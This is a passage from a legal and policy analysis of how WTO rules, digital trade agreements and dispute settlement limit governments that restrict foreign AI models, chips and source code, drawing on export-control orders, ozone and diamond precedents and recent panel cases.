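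The licence order on Anthropic's models was more clearly based on safety. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a company had reportedly warned officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later, the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5.

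The order cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, but it applied to every foreign person, including a hospital employee in an allied country. That scope is far broader than the military clause. The United States may not need the clause, however, because the GATS mainly protects foreign services and their suppliers. It does much less to require governments to let their own companies serve customers abroad. A country may therefore face almost no GATS complaint for withholding its own chatbot from foreigners, although it can face a serious one for blocking a foreign chatbot.

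The November 2026 rule deals with remote access by restricting chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing that route around the earlier controls. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's aim of undermining the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. The rule also requires licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere.

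Singapore could complain under the GATT that its buyers need licences when buyers in other countries do not. There is no emergency in US relations with Singapore, but the United States could use the military-supply clause if it had evidence that chips sold there were reaching a foreign army. Evidence that a Chinese company was using the chips to train a shopping assistant would not be enough.

China's foreign ministry accuses the United States of "overstretching" the concept of national security, but in October 2026 China proposed its own limits on exports of certain advanced AI models. If another WTO member challenged those limits, China could rely on the same security exceptions.

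## Can other agreements widen or narrow the room to act?

A government can easily narrow its room to act by signing another agreement. Digital trade agreements, for example, limit what a regulator may demand from foreign developers, which mainly affects the producer-based rule, and some forbid the border charge on downloads. Other agreements seldom widen a government's room to act, because a country that loses market access keeps its WTO rights unless it gives them up or the WTO's members waive them. A safety treaty among a few allies would therefore not by itself make the country-based ban lawful.

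### Clauses that protect source code

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers translate into a working program. Software companies worry that governments will make them disclose it before they can sell in a country, then pass it to local competitors. Many recent trade agreements therefore forbid governments from requiring this disclosure.

Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* reproduces Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. The article bars a member from requiring access to source code owned by someone from another member as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software, or a product containing it. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A chatbot with millions of subscribers is presumably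 mass-market, but a model built for one bank probably isn't. Governments may require changes to code that breaks their laws, but the article has no express exception for a regulator that wants to read the code.

The source code rule in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) is not limited to mass-market software. The rule, Article 19.16 in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, also protects any algorithm expressed in the source code. But it lets a regulator obtain the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks.

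Critics think this exception is too narrow. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, argues that regulators can see code only after someone has been harmed and has complained, so they cannot run routine audits. Public Citizen (2025) reads the clause similarly and adds that it limits audits by outside experts. The software industry group BSA (2025) replies that the USMCA does not stop Congress from passing new AI laws.

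The critics' reading gives little weight to the words "inspection" and "examination", neither of which requires an injury or a complaint. A regulator that examines one named model before its release can reasonably claim to be conducting a specific examination. A rule requiring every developer to hand over its code before selling anything looks much more like the demand that the article forbids. The criticism about outside auditors is stronger, because the exception covers only making the code available to the regulator or a court.

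### Would a safety audit breach them?

Much depends on what the audit needs.

| What the regulator demands before sale | Effect of the source-code clauses |
|---|---|
| Answers to test questions through the ordinary interface | None |
| A description of the training data and safety tests | None, unless it has to reveal a protected algorithm |
| The model's weights | Probably none, but developers could dispute this |
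| The code that trains or runs the model | Forbidden unless an exception applies |

Weights fit the wording of these clauses badly, since a training program produces them and nobody writes them. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps and protects it only if the source code expresses it. A developer could argue that the weights are in substance the algorithm because they determine what the model does. TACD, an alliance of consumer groups, expects manufacturers to make a similar argument about right-to-repair laws, invoking source-code clauses to withhold compiled programs. The wording seems to favor the regulator, but the point is untested.

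According to Policy Options, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, asked in November 2025 for an AI annex to the USMCA. The annex would stop governments from requiring companies to disclose the inner workings of AI systems, including weights, as a condition of sale. The magazine at one point calls this an American proposal, though it also says the association does not speak for the US government. As of 18 October 2026, ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) listed the digital chapter as unchanged and negotiations as continuing.

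An annex of that kind would weaken the producer-based rule most for models with hidden abilities, which ordinary testing can miss. The EU's trade agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, is a better template for regulators. It lets public authorities and testing bodies examine source code before or after import to check that software complies with the law, subject to safeguards against disclosure.

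If an audit did breach a clause, the importing country could still rely on the general exceptions, which the CPTPP and the USMCA both incorporate from the GATS. It would have to explain why it needed the code when it could test the finished model. The country would therefore be wise to ask for code only when a safety case leaves a serious doubt, and to read it at the developer's offices.

The clauses protect only people and companies from the countries that signed, so an importing country might exempt its treaty partners from code inspections while still inspecting everyone else's code. That would invite a most-favoured-nation complaint. Brazil lost its health defence of the tyre ban because of a similar exemption for its Mercosur partners.

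### Other limits in digital trade agreements

The USMCA also restricts the other two designs. Article 19.4 requires each member to treat digital products from the other members no worse than other like digital products. The definition of a digital product covers computer programs that are made for commercial sale or distribution and can be sent electronically, so it should include a commercial download of model weights. If the United States left Mexico off its list of adequate countries, Mexico could challenge the exclusion without first settling whether a download is a good or a service. Article 19.3 forbids customs duties, fees and other charges connected with importing digital products sent electronically, which would rule out the border charge on a Mexican download.

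Article 19.12 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement forbids a member country to require companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business there. A Canadian regulator therefore could not readily require an American developer to host its model in Canada so that inspectors could reach it.

Clauses written for AI are much weaker. Li and Tanita (2025), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, examined the five trade agreements they found with provisions dedicated to AI. All five involve Singapore or New Zealand, and their partners include Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The provisions are 150 to 350 words long, and none defines AI. The earliest, in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, encourages governments to promote ethical frameworks and consider principles such as transparency and fairness. The two British agreements encourage the parties to take risk-based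 approaches into account. An exporting country could cite those clauses against a ban that ignores each product's risk, but they are unlikely to decide a case because they only encourage such approaches.

Recent American deals vary more. Memoranda that the United States signed with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea in 2025 promise cooperation on AI, including between government testing institutes, without creating legal duties. But the trade agreement it signed with Malaysia in October 2025 would forbid Malaysia to require American companies to hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. "Technology" and "proprietary knowledge" describe model weights much better than "source code" does, so a Malaysian regulator would find it harder to inspect an American model's weights than a Canadian one would.

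### The Agreement on Electronic Commerce

The Agreement on Electronic Commerce, the largest digital trade agreement so far, will restrict AI law less than its size suggests. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) contains the text, which 67 WTO members support, counting the EU and each of its 27 states. Supporters include China, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, India or Brazil.

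Most of the agreement covers everyday matters such as electronic signatures, online contracts, paperless customs forms, spam and consumer protection. Many of its duties only require governments to "endeavour" to do something. It recognises the benefit of letting people use lawful online services of their choice, but a model that the importing country has banned is not a lawful service there. Under the agreement, governments should also try to ensure that goods and, where applicable, services sold online are safe in normal use, which mildly supports a safety-case requirement.

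The agreement has no clause on source code and no general right to move data across borders. The United States withdrew its support for such rules in 2023 to leave more room for domestic regulation. Critics of earlier drafts included Bot Populi, a site about digital policy, which warned that a ban on demanding source code would threaten algorithmic accountability. It also considered the security exceptions that the draft borrowed from the WTO too narrow for AI that runs or attacks critical infrastructure. The final text still borrows them, along with the general exceptions, so a party that restricted foreign AI would have the same defences as under the GATT and the GATS.

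The participants wanted to add the agreement to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, which contains agreements that bind only the members that accept them. That requires a consensus of WTO members, which they failed to reach in February and December 2025. On 28 March 2026, the participants adopted interim arrangements to use the agreement among themselves while they keep trying to add it to Annex 4. It enters into force after 45 acceptances. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so the EU and 18 others would be enough.

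Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026) reports a target of mid-2027 for entry into force. The EU cannot join until the European Parliament consents, according to the Parliament's *Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026).

Other members question whether the participants may use WTO institutions for an agreement that the WTO has not adopted. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to receive the acceptances, and the text assigns WTO staff to service the agreement. Third World Network reported that some trade envoys called her role a "gross violation" of the founding treaty. India and Pakistan put the matter on the July agenda of the General Council, where all members meet, and Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes the debate. Pakistan objected that nobody had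 consulted the other members, though it did not object to the agreement's contents. The United States insisted that it was not a WTO agreement. Okonjo-Iweala replied that her role complied with international law and that no WTO rule prevented it.

The objectors have a fair point about who decides how the WTO uses its staff. But that does not make the agreement invalid among the governments that accept it, because states may make treaties with each other without the WTO's permission.

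An AI safety agreement would probably meet the same resistance as a proposed agreement on making investment easier. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) notes that 131 members back the investment agreement. They have tried twelve times to add it to the WTO's rules, but objections, mainly from India, have blocked it every time. An AI agreement with an import ban would also shut some exporters out of a market, which the investment agreement doesn't do.

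### The end of the moratorium on digital duties

In 1998, WTO members declared that they would continue not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed this moratorium about every two years. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, explains that it was a political commitment that no member could enforce through a WTO dispute. Members disagreed about what it covered. Indonesia thought it applied only to the transmission, not to the content, such as a film, and created a tariff line for some intangible goods sent electronically.

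The moratorium lapsed at the end of March 2026, after a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Türkiye for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members had accepted. According to Jose, the disagreement was about length, since both countries were willing to renew the moratorium for two years. Türkiye dropped its opposition to a temporary extension in May, but a General Council meeting in October again ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

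Since 8 May, 23 governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Mexico, have been committed to keeping the moratorium among themselves (Reuters, *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties*, 2026). The Agreement on Electronic Commerce would make a similar promise binding on its parties. Its Article 11 expressly includes the content of a transmission, so it would cover a file of model weights and probably a chatbot's answers. The article allows internal taxes and fees that comply with WTO rules, but a charge that only foreign developers pay would be hard to justify under that exception.

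Suppose Japan wanted to charge a customs duty on downloaded models. The 23-member commitment is an obstacle if the model comes from Britain, and the Agreement on Electronic Commerce would be another once it was in force. Neither applies to a model from Brazil. But if the GATT covers downloads, Japan could not charge duty on the Brazilian model while admitting a like British one duty-free, because that would breach most-favoured-nation treatment. The end of the moratorium therefore removes an obstacle to duties on all foreign downloads, but it does little to allow a charge that depends on the exporting country's safety rules.

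### The ozone treaty's limits on outsiders

The best precedent for a safety treaty that restricts trade with outsiders is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Governments agreed to cut the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They feared that factories would move to countries outside the treaty, much as a strict AI regulator fears that developers will. Article 4 therefore cut off trade with non-parties in steps:

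1. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties.
2. From 1993, they had to ban exports of those chemicals to non-parties.
3. They agreed to stop importing certain products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.
4. They considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

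The fourth step is closest to the plan by Trager and colleagues, which would ban goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains. An inspector can find CFCs in a refrigerator's cooling system, but it is much harder to prove that a factory once used them to clean a circuit board, or that an engineer used an uncertified model to design the board.

Article 4 also lets parties trade with a country that has not joined if a meeting of the parties finds that the country fully complies with the treaty's controls and has submitted data to show it. A country that objected to joining could therefore keep its market access by matching the treaty's results. A government drafting a country-based ban could copy this exception to help satisfy the shrimp rulings, though the ban would still shut out careful companies whose governments did not comply.

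No country ever challenged these restrictions under the GATT or at the WTO. During the negotiations, a GATT secretariat lawyer advised that the general exceptions could cover them, but left the final judgment to the GATT's members. The threat of losing trade probably encouraged some governments to join, but so did a ten-year grace period for developing countries and a fund that paid to convert their factories. Every UN member has now joined, so almost no country remains outside the agreement to bring a challenge.

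The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent for a broad AI treaty with a scientific basis and help for poorer members, but it is weak support for a country acting alone. CFCs were also an easier target for a treaty than AI models are, because the banned product itself caused the damage and governments could count the tonnes each country produced.

### Conflict diamonds and the waiver

Governments that don't want to rely on an untested defence can ask the other WTO members to waive the rules. They did so for conflict diamonds, after rebel groups in Angola and Sierra Leone sold rough diamonds to pay for their wars in the 1990s. Under the Kimberley Process, which began in January 2003, participating governments certify that the rough diamonds they export have not financed such groups. They ship the stones in tamper-resistant containers and may trade rough diamonds only with other participants.

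The ban on trade with non-participants depends on the country a diamond comes from. In May 2003, the WTO's General Council waived three GATT duties: most-favoured-nation treatment, the prohibition on import and export bans, and the rule that any such restrictions must treat countries alike. The waiver covered measures taken since January, and members have extended it several times. The Council granted it for legal certainty and left open whether the restrictions needed a waiver, since the exceptions for public morals, life or security might have covered them.

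A waiver goes through these stages under Article IX of the WTO's founding treaty:

1. The governments that want it submit a request to the relevant council, such as the Council for Trade in Goods or the Council for Trade in Services.
2. The council considers the request for up to 90 days and reports to the ministers, or to the General Council between their meetings.
3. Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, three-quarters of all members can approve the waiver in a vote, which means 125 of the present 166.
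4. The decision has to state the exceptional circumstances that justify the waiver, its conditions and the date it ends.
5. Members review it every year if it lasts longer than a year.

Under the rules, a waiver is easier to obtain than a place in Annex 4, because members can vote to approve it over a single objection. In practice, members nearly always decide by consensus, and few governments want to set a precedent for voting because they might lose later votes.

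A waiver for the example law would have to cover the GATS as well as the GATT, or it would protect the ban on robots and leave the ban on chatbots open to challenge. The request would also have to list the inadequate countries or specify who would identify them. Kimberley's founders included nearly every important producer and buyer of rough diamonds, so the Kimberley waiver harmed few members that could vote on it. An AI waiver that excluded models from China, the United States or India would turn a major trading power into an opponent. WTO negotiations were also stalled at the end of November 2026, when WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) reported that no negotiating area had returned to substantive talks. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

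Even a waiver does not rule out a non-violation complaint from a member that loses expected benefits.

### Could a free-trade area shelter an AI pact?

Governments that share AI safety rules might instead form a trade agreement and give each other's products easier access. GATT Article XXIV and GATS Article V let members of such agreements treat each other better than they treat outsiders. The USMCA cites both in its first article, according to the World Trade Institute's *United States* (2018). Both articles set two tests that a narrow AI pact would struggle to pass.

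| Test | Goods | Services | A pact limited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much trade the parties free among themselves | Substantially all trade in products from the parties | Substantial coverage of sectors, trade volume and modes of supply, with almost no discrimination in them | Covers a few products and perhaps one or two service sectors |
| How the parties treat outsiders | Barriers no higher than before the agreement | Overall barriers in each sector no higher than before | Raises barriers if it bans outsiders' AI |

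Nobody has fixed a percentage for "substantially all" trade. In *Turkey – Textiles* (1999), the Appellate Body said it means less than all trade but considerably more than some of it. If chips and robots made up 5% of the trade between five allies, an agreement to free trade only in those goods would not cover the other 95%.

The allies could solve the coverage problem by adding an AI chapter to a broad agreement they already have, such as the CPTPP. This might protect a modest preference, such as faster review of safety cases from partner countries. It would not protect a new ban on imports from all other countries, because the second test concerns the treatment of outsiders. In the Turkish case, Turkey had imposed quotas on Indian textiles when it formed a customs union with the European Communities, and argued that the union required them. The Appellate Body ruled that a member relying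 on Article XXIV must show that the union would have been impossible without the measure. Turkey could have checked the origin of textiles instead. The same reasoning applies to AI, because countries can form a free-trade area without banning chatbots from non-members.

Another obstacle is that GATS Article V generally entitles a company from an outside country to a trade agreement's benefits if it has a subsidiary in one of the member countries and does substantial business there. An American developer with a large operation in Canada could therefore claim the treatment that the CPTPP promised to Canadian suppliers, even if the United States had no adequate AI law. The example law, which applies according to where the developer is based, would need an exception for such subsidiaries.

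### What a treaty can do to countries that did not sign it

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce expressly provides that it creates neither rights nor obligations for WTO members that have not joined. An AI safety treaty could oblige Japan and Canada to ban uncertified models, but if India had not joined, the treaty could not take away its right to complain about the ban.

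The treaty could still help Japan and Canada defend themselves. In the shrimp dispute, the Appellate Body used environmental treaties as evidence that turtles were in danger and that countries ought to protect them together. An AI treaty with many members could be evidence that they took a risk seriously, and the talks that produced it would help to satisfy the duty to negotiate with all the main exporters. But in a dispute over European limits on genetically modified crops, a panel decided in 2006 that it did not have to take a biosafety treaty into account when interpreting WTO rules, because the treaty did not bind the United States, Canada and Argentina, which had brought the case.

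Even countries that sign another agreement may keep more WTO rights than they expect. Peru charged extra duties on imported sugar, maize, rice and milk when world prices were low. When Guatemala complained, Peru replied that Guatemala had accepted the duties in a free-trade agreement between them, which Peru had not yet ratified. The Appellate Body rejected this argument in 2015. It held that members who want to change their WTO obligations must use the WTO's own routes, such as amendments, waivers and the free-trade-area rules. A state that joined the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues and later lost its certificate might therefore still bring a WTO case, unless it had clearly promised not to.

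The American agreement with Malaysia shows how a treaty can spread an import restriction to another country without making it lawful under WTO rules. If the United States restricts imports from a third country for economic or national security reasons, Malaysia would, under the agreement's text, adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one, in a way that respects its sovereign interests. If the United States banned Chinese AI models and Malaysia followed, China could bring a WTO complaint against Malaysia. Malaysia could not use its promise to the United States as a defence, and would have to defend the ban with its own evidence and under its own WTO commitments.

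## What happens if the restriction is challenged?

If another WTO member challenges the restriction, the importing country can usually keep it in force for well over a year while a panel considers the case. Whether the complainant can then get a binding ruling depends on which two countries are involved. China could get one against the EU but not against the United States, which can stop the case by appealing to an Appellate Body that has no members. India could not count on a binding ruling against the EU either. Even if the complainant wins, developers get no damages for lost sales.

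### From complaint to report

The table compares the normal time limits for each stage of a WTO case with the dates Naidu gives for DS623, China's complaint about the American clean energy bonus.

| Stage | Normal limit | DS623 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before the complainant may request a panel | Requested 26 March 2024 |
| Setting up a panel | The defending member can block only the first request | 23 September 2024 |
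| Panel report | Nine months after members set up the panel | 30 January 2026 |
| Adoption or appeal | 60 days | The United States appealed in February 2026 |
| Appeal | 90 days | Nobody can hear it |
| Compliance | Usually no more than 15 months | Not reached |
| Arbitration over retaliation | 60 days | Not reached |

Panels often miss these time limits. The panel in DS623 took 22 months to produce a report, even though the United States did not contest the breach and the limits for subsidy complaints are shorter. A dispute about whether foreign models are dangerous would involve far more contested evidence. If a panel took equally long and developers replaced their models every six months, the law would have shut out three or four generations of models before the panel ruled. The panel cannot suspend the law in the meantime.

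Some claims end early because domestic politics changes. China's complaint originally also covered a tax credit for clean vehicles, but China dropped that claim after Congress ended the credit in July 2025. Other disputes last for years. The one over meat labels took seven years from the first complaint to the repeal of the American rule, and the one over dolphin-safe tuna took ten.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

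The Appellate Body is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each case. METI's *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a Japanese government account, describes how the members' terms ran out one by one from June 2017. Only one member was left in December 2019, and none after December 2020.

Appointments to the Appellate Body need a consensus, so a single government can block them. The United States had done so 102 times by 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), and 132 members supported the proposal to start filling the seats. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019.

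Because of the vacancies on the Appellate Body, the losing party can block a panel's ruling by appealing it, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void". Members adopt a panel report automatically unless they all agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals. An appeal postpones adoption until the Appellate Body has finished, which it cannot do while its seats are vacant. Without adoption, the loser has no duty to comply and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

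In DS623, the panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The United States appealed, which removed the report from the agenda of the February meeting where members would have considered it. At that meeting, the United States also blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The October deadline then passed without becoming binding.

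Naidu thinks that being able to appeal into the void also makes the quality of a legal defence less important. She cites Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, who found it odd that the United States had relied only on public morals when a defence based on health or conservation was more plausible. A government with a poorly drafted AI ban could be just as careless about its defence if it expected to make such an appeal.

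By July 2026, according to Naidu, governments had appealed more than thirty panel rulings in this way. Developing countries, including India and Indonesia, had made more than half of the appeals, so the United States is no longer the only government to benefit from the lack of a working Appellate Body.

### The interim appeal arrangement

In April 2020, a group of members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its participants promise to take any appeal in a dispute with each other to arbitration, which WTO rules already allowed, and not to the Appellate Body. It works in these steps:

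1. The panel gives its final report to the two governments before publishing it.
2. If either government wants to appeal, it asks the panel to suspend its work and files the appeal with arbitrators.
3. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a standing pool of ten, review the legal points, normally within 90 days.
4. Their award binds both governments without a vote by other members, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply.

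If nobody appeals, members adopt the panel report in the ordinary way.

Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), from March, lists 34 participants, or 61 WTO members if each EU state counts separately. They include the EU, China, Japan, Britain, Canada, Brazil, Singapore and Malaysia. Cambodia joined in September, bringing the total to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The United States, India, Indonesia and Russia have not joined. Neither have Taiwan and South Korea, which matters for a ban on chips because they are two of the largest producers.

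The arrangement has had few appeals so far. The first award, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from the EU. The second, in July 2025, went against China in a dispute with the EU over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain unable to hear appeals for years and hope that the arrangement will eventually include every member.

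### Three pairs of countries

Suppose the importing country adopts the country-based ban and loses before a panel. The outcome would differ for these three complaints:

| Complaint | Who participates in the arrangement | What the losing importer can do |
|---|---|---|
| China against the EU | Both | Appeal to arbitrators, whose award is binding |
| China against the United States | Only China | Appeal into the void |
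| India against the EU | Only the EU | Appeal into the void, unless both agree to arbitrate |

If the EU left China off its list, China could pursue a WTO case to a final ruling. The EU might win on appeal, but if it lost, it would have to change the law or face retaliation. Abandoning the appeal arrangement would also be awkward for the EU, which helped create it and has won an award against China under it.

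A Chinese complaint against the United States would probably end as DS623 did. The panel's reasoning might help China politically, and other governments could cite it, but China would have no authorised way to enforce the ruling. China could raise its own duties anyway, but that would also breach WTO rules. An American complaint about those duties could go unresolved in the same way, because China could appeal too.

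India's position against the EU is less certain. The EU says it wants every dispute to have a real appeal, but it has appealed into the void against countries outside the arrangement. It did so in September 2025 after Indonesia won a case about duties on biodiesel (Bahamas Trade Info, *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel*, 2025), and again that November over duties on Indonesian steel. Indonesia also appealed parts of the steel ruling. Kanth reports that the EU had repeatedly asked Indonesia to use the interim arrangement in the steel dispute, which gives the EU a partial excuse.

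India could accept arbitration for one case without joining the interim appeal arrangement (MPIA). Türkiye did this in its 2022 dispute with the EU over medicines. But India might hesitate, because it has itself appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear cases. It did so in December 2023, when it appealed a ruling that the EU had won against Indian tariffs on phones and other electronics.

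### What the winner gets

WTO remedies apply only to the future, so a government that loses a case owes nothing for the years its law was in force. Pahis's *Appeals after the Appellate Body* notes that even these remedies become available only after all appeals are over, so delay itself benefits the government defending the law. If a developer lost $50 million in sales while its government fought the case, neither could recover the money through the WTO.

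Suing in a domestic court is seldom an alternative. The American statute that implements the WTO agreements bars private parties from challenging government action for breaching those agreements. The EU's Court of Justice generally refuses to review whether EU laws comply with WTO rules, with narrow exceptions for laws that implement a particular WTO obligation or expressly refer to one.

After the EU lost a WTO case over its banana import rules and failed to correct them, the United States retaliated with duties of 100 per cent on various European goods. These included batteries made by FIAMM, an Italian company with no part in the banana trade. FIAMM sought compensation from the EU, but the Court of Justice rejected its claim in 2008. If an AI restriction led to similar retaliation, European cheese makers or car factories could lose customers abroad, and they would have no claim against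 the government that imposed the restriction.

Retaliation is the main sanction. The country that wins the dispute may withdraw trade benefits from the loser, up to the value of the trade the winner is losing. In 2019, for example, arbitrators let the United States retaliate by about $7.5 billion a year over European subsidies to Airbus. The amount depends on what the arbitrators assume would have happened if the loser had complied.

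After winning the online betting case, Antigua claimed about $3.4 billion a year from the United States, but the arbitrators allowed only $21 million. They assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, so they did not count Antigua's other lost business. An importing country that lost a case over a country-based ban could similarly argue that it might have complied by switching to a producer-based rule. If the arbitrators agreed, the exporting country could count only the lost sales of developers able to produce an acceptable safety case.

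A small country that retaliates with duties on imports from a large one mostly hurts its own consumers. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend protection for American intellectual property. In a dispute over AI, a small country could similarly be allowed to suspend copyright in the importing country's software, although foreign investors might dislike it.

### Indonesia's claim over palm oil

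Even if nobody appeals, a government can wait more than a year before it may retaliate, as Indonesia's palm oil case against the EU shows. WTO members adopted the panel report in February 2025, and the EU had twelve months to comply. In March 2026, Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate by $2.8 billion to $5.6 billion a year, in goods, services or intellectual property, according to World Trade Scanner's *Indonesia Seeks $2.8–$5.6 Billion Retaliation Against EU in Palm Oil Dispute* (2026). The EU objected to these figures, which are Indonesia's own estimate. The objection sent the question to arbitration, and Indonesia could not retaliate until the arbitrators had decided.

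The EU amended its palm oil rules on 10 April. Normally a compliance panel would decide whether such changes are good enough, but WTO rules also set a short deadline for requesting retaliation, and the two procedures overlap. In June the EU and Indonesia settled the order of the procedures in a sequencing agreement. EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) explains that the agreement suspends the arbitration over the amount of retaliation, keeps Indonesia's right to retaliate later, and allows the two sides to arbitrate an appeal over compliance. So at this stage both governments have chosen not to appeal into the void, though they could have.

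On 8 July, however, the European Parliament objected to the amended rules, so they could not take effect in September as planned. A government that promises the WTO that it will fix an AI law may have the same trouble with its own legislature. By July, sixteen months after the report was adopted, the EU had not complied and Indonesia had not retaliated. The two signed a free-trade agreement that November (Euronews, *European Union and Indonesia sign free trade deal after decade of talks*, 2026), which gives both a reason to settle.

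### Responses outside the WTO

An exporting country may retaliate without going to a WTO panel. Section 301 of the American Trade Act of 1974 lets officials investigate a foreign policy they consider unfair and impose duties in response. The policy need not concern goods. In 2020, the United States announced duties of 25 per cent on French products such as cosmetics and handbags because of a French tax on digital services, but suspended them before they took effect. It could respond to a foreign ban on American chatbots in the same way.

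Brazil is challenging two sets of US Section 301 duties. One adds 25 per cent to Brazilian products and the other, which followed an investigation into forced labour, adds 12.5 per cent. Both have exemptions. Brazil argues that the duties breach the GATT and the WTO's dispute settlement rules, which forbid members to decide for themselves that another member has broken the agreements and then punish it. Consultations in September 2026 failed, and on 24 November the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel. A second request would succeed, but the United States could appeal the panel's ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases, and so leave the dispute unresolved. It made such an appeal in October 2020, after a panel ruled against its Section 301 duties on Chinese goods.

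Since 2021, EU law has also allowed the bloc to retaliate against a country that loses to it before a WTO panel, appeals to the defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. Some exporting countries could instead use a regional trade agreement, as Mexico could by challenging an American ban under the USMCA, whose panels have no appeal stage.

These responses hurt small importing countries most. If a country of five million people required safety cases from American developers, the United States could still impose Section 301 duties that the country could not afford to match, even if the rule fully complied with WTO law.

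### Does WTO law still restrain large economies?

Naidu argues that a large economy can break the rules, appeal to an Appellate Body that has no members to hear the case, and carry on, while a small one that wins a case usually lacks the market power to retaliate. She also points to the temporary 10 per cent surcharge that the United States placed on nearly all imported goods in February 2026, citing its balance of payments. USTR responded to the DS623 ruling by expressing "serious doubts" about whether the WTO can regulate trade under present conditions.

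WTO (2026) estimates that import restrictions introduced since 2009 and still in force covered 21.3 per cent of world imports by mid-2026, the highest share it has recorded. Many of those restrictions are lawful, so the figure does not measure breaches of WTO law.

The opposing view is that most governments still act as if the rules bind them. They keep bringing cases, and participants in the interim arrangement have given up the easiest way to escape a ruling. Türkiye, which has not joined, could have escaped a panel report on its treatment of Chinese electric vehicles by appealing it. Instead, the two countries have repeatedly asked for more time to negotiate, most recently until 17 December 2026.

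The EU's record supports both views. In August 2026, it let members adopt a report on its duties on Indonesian fatty acids, but this was easy to accept because it had won on almost every point. The EU described its one loss as a narrow matter of exchange rates (Freight News, *WTO members adopt panel report regarding EU duties on fatty acids*, 2026). Stronger evidence comes from a single meeting in November 2025, when members adopted a compliance ruling in the frozen fries dispute between the EU and Colombia, which both belong to the arrangement, and the EU announced its appeal against Indonesia over steel (Bahamas Trade Info, *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case*, 2025).

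How restrained a country is therefore seems to depend less on its size than on whether it has given up the option of a blocking appeal and whether the other side can hurt it economically. Both pressures would apply to an EU restriction on Chinese AI, but neither would apply to an American restriction on Kenyan AI.

Members are discussing a simple remedy, making panel reports final, and held an information session on it in October 2026. This would end appeals "into the void" without reviving the Appellate Body, but panels would then make the final decision on questions that the Appellate Body left open. The change would also need the agreement of the governments that now make such appeals.
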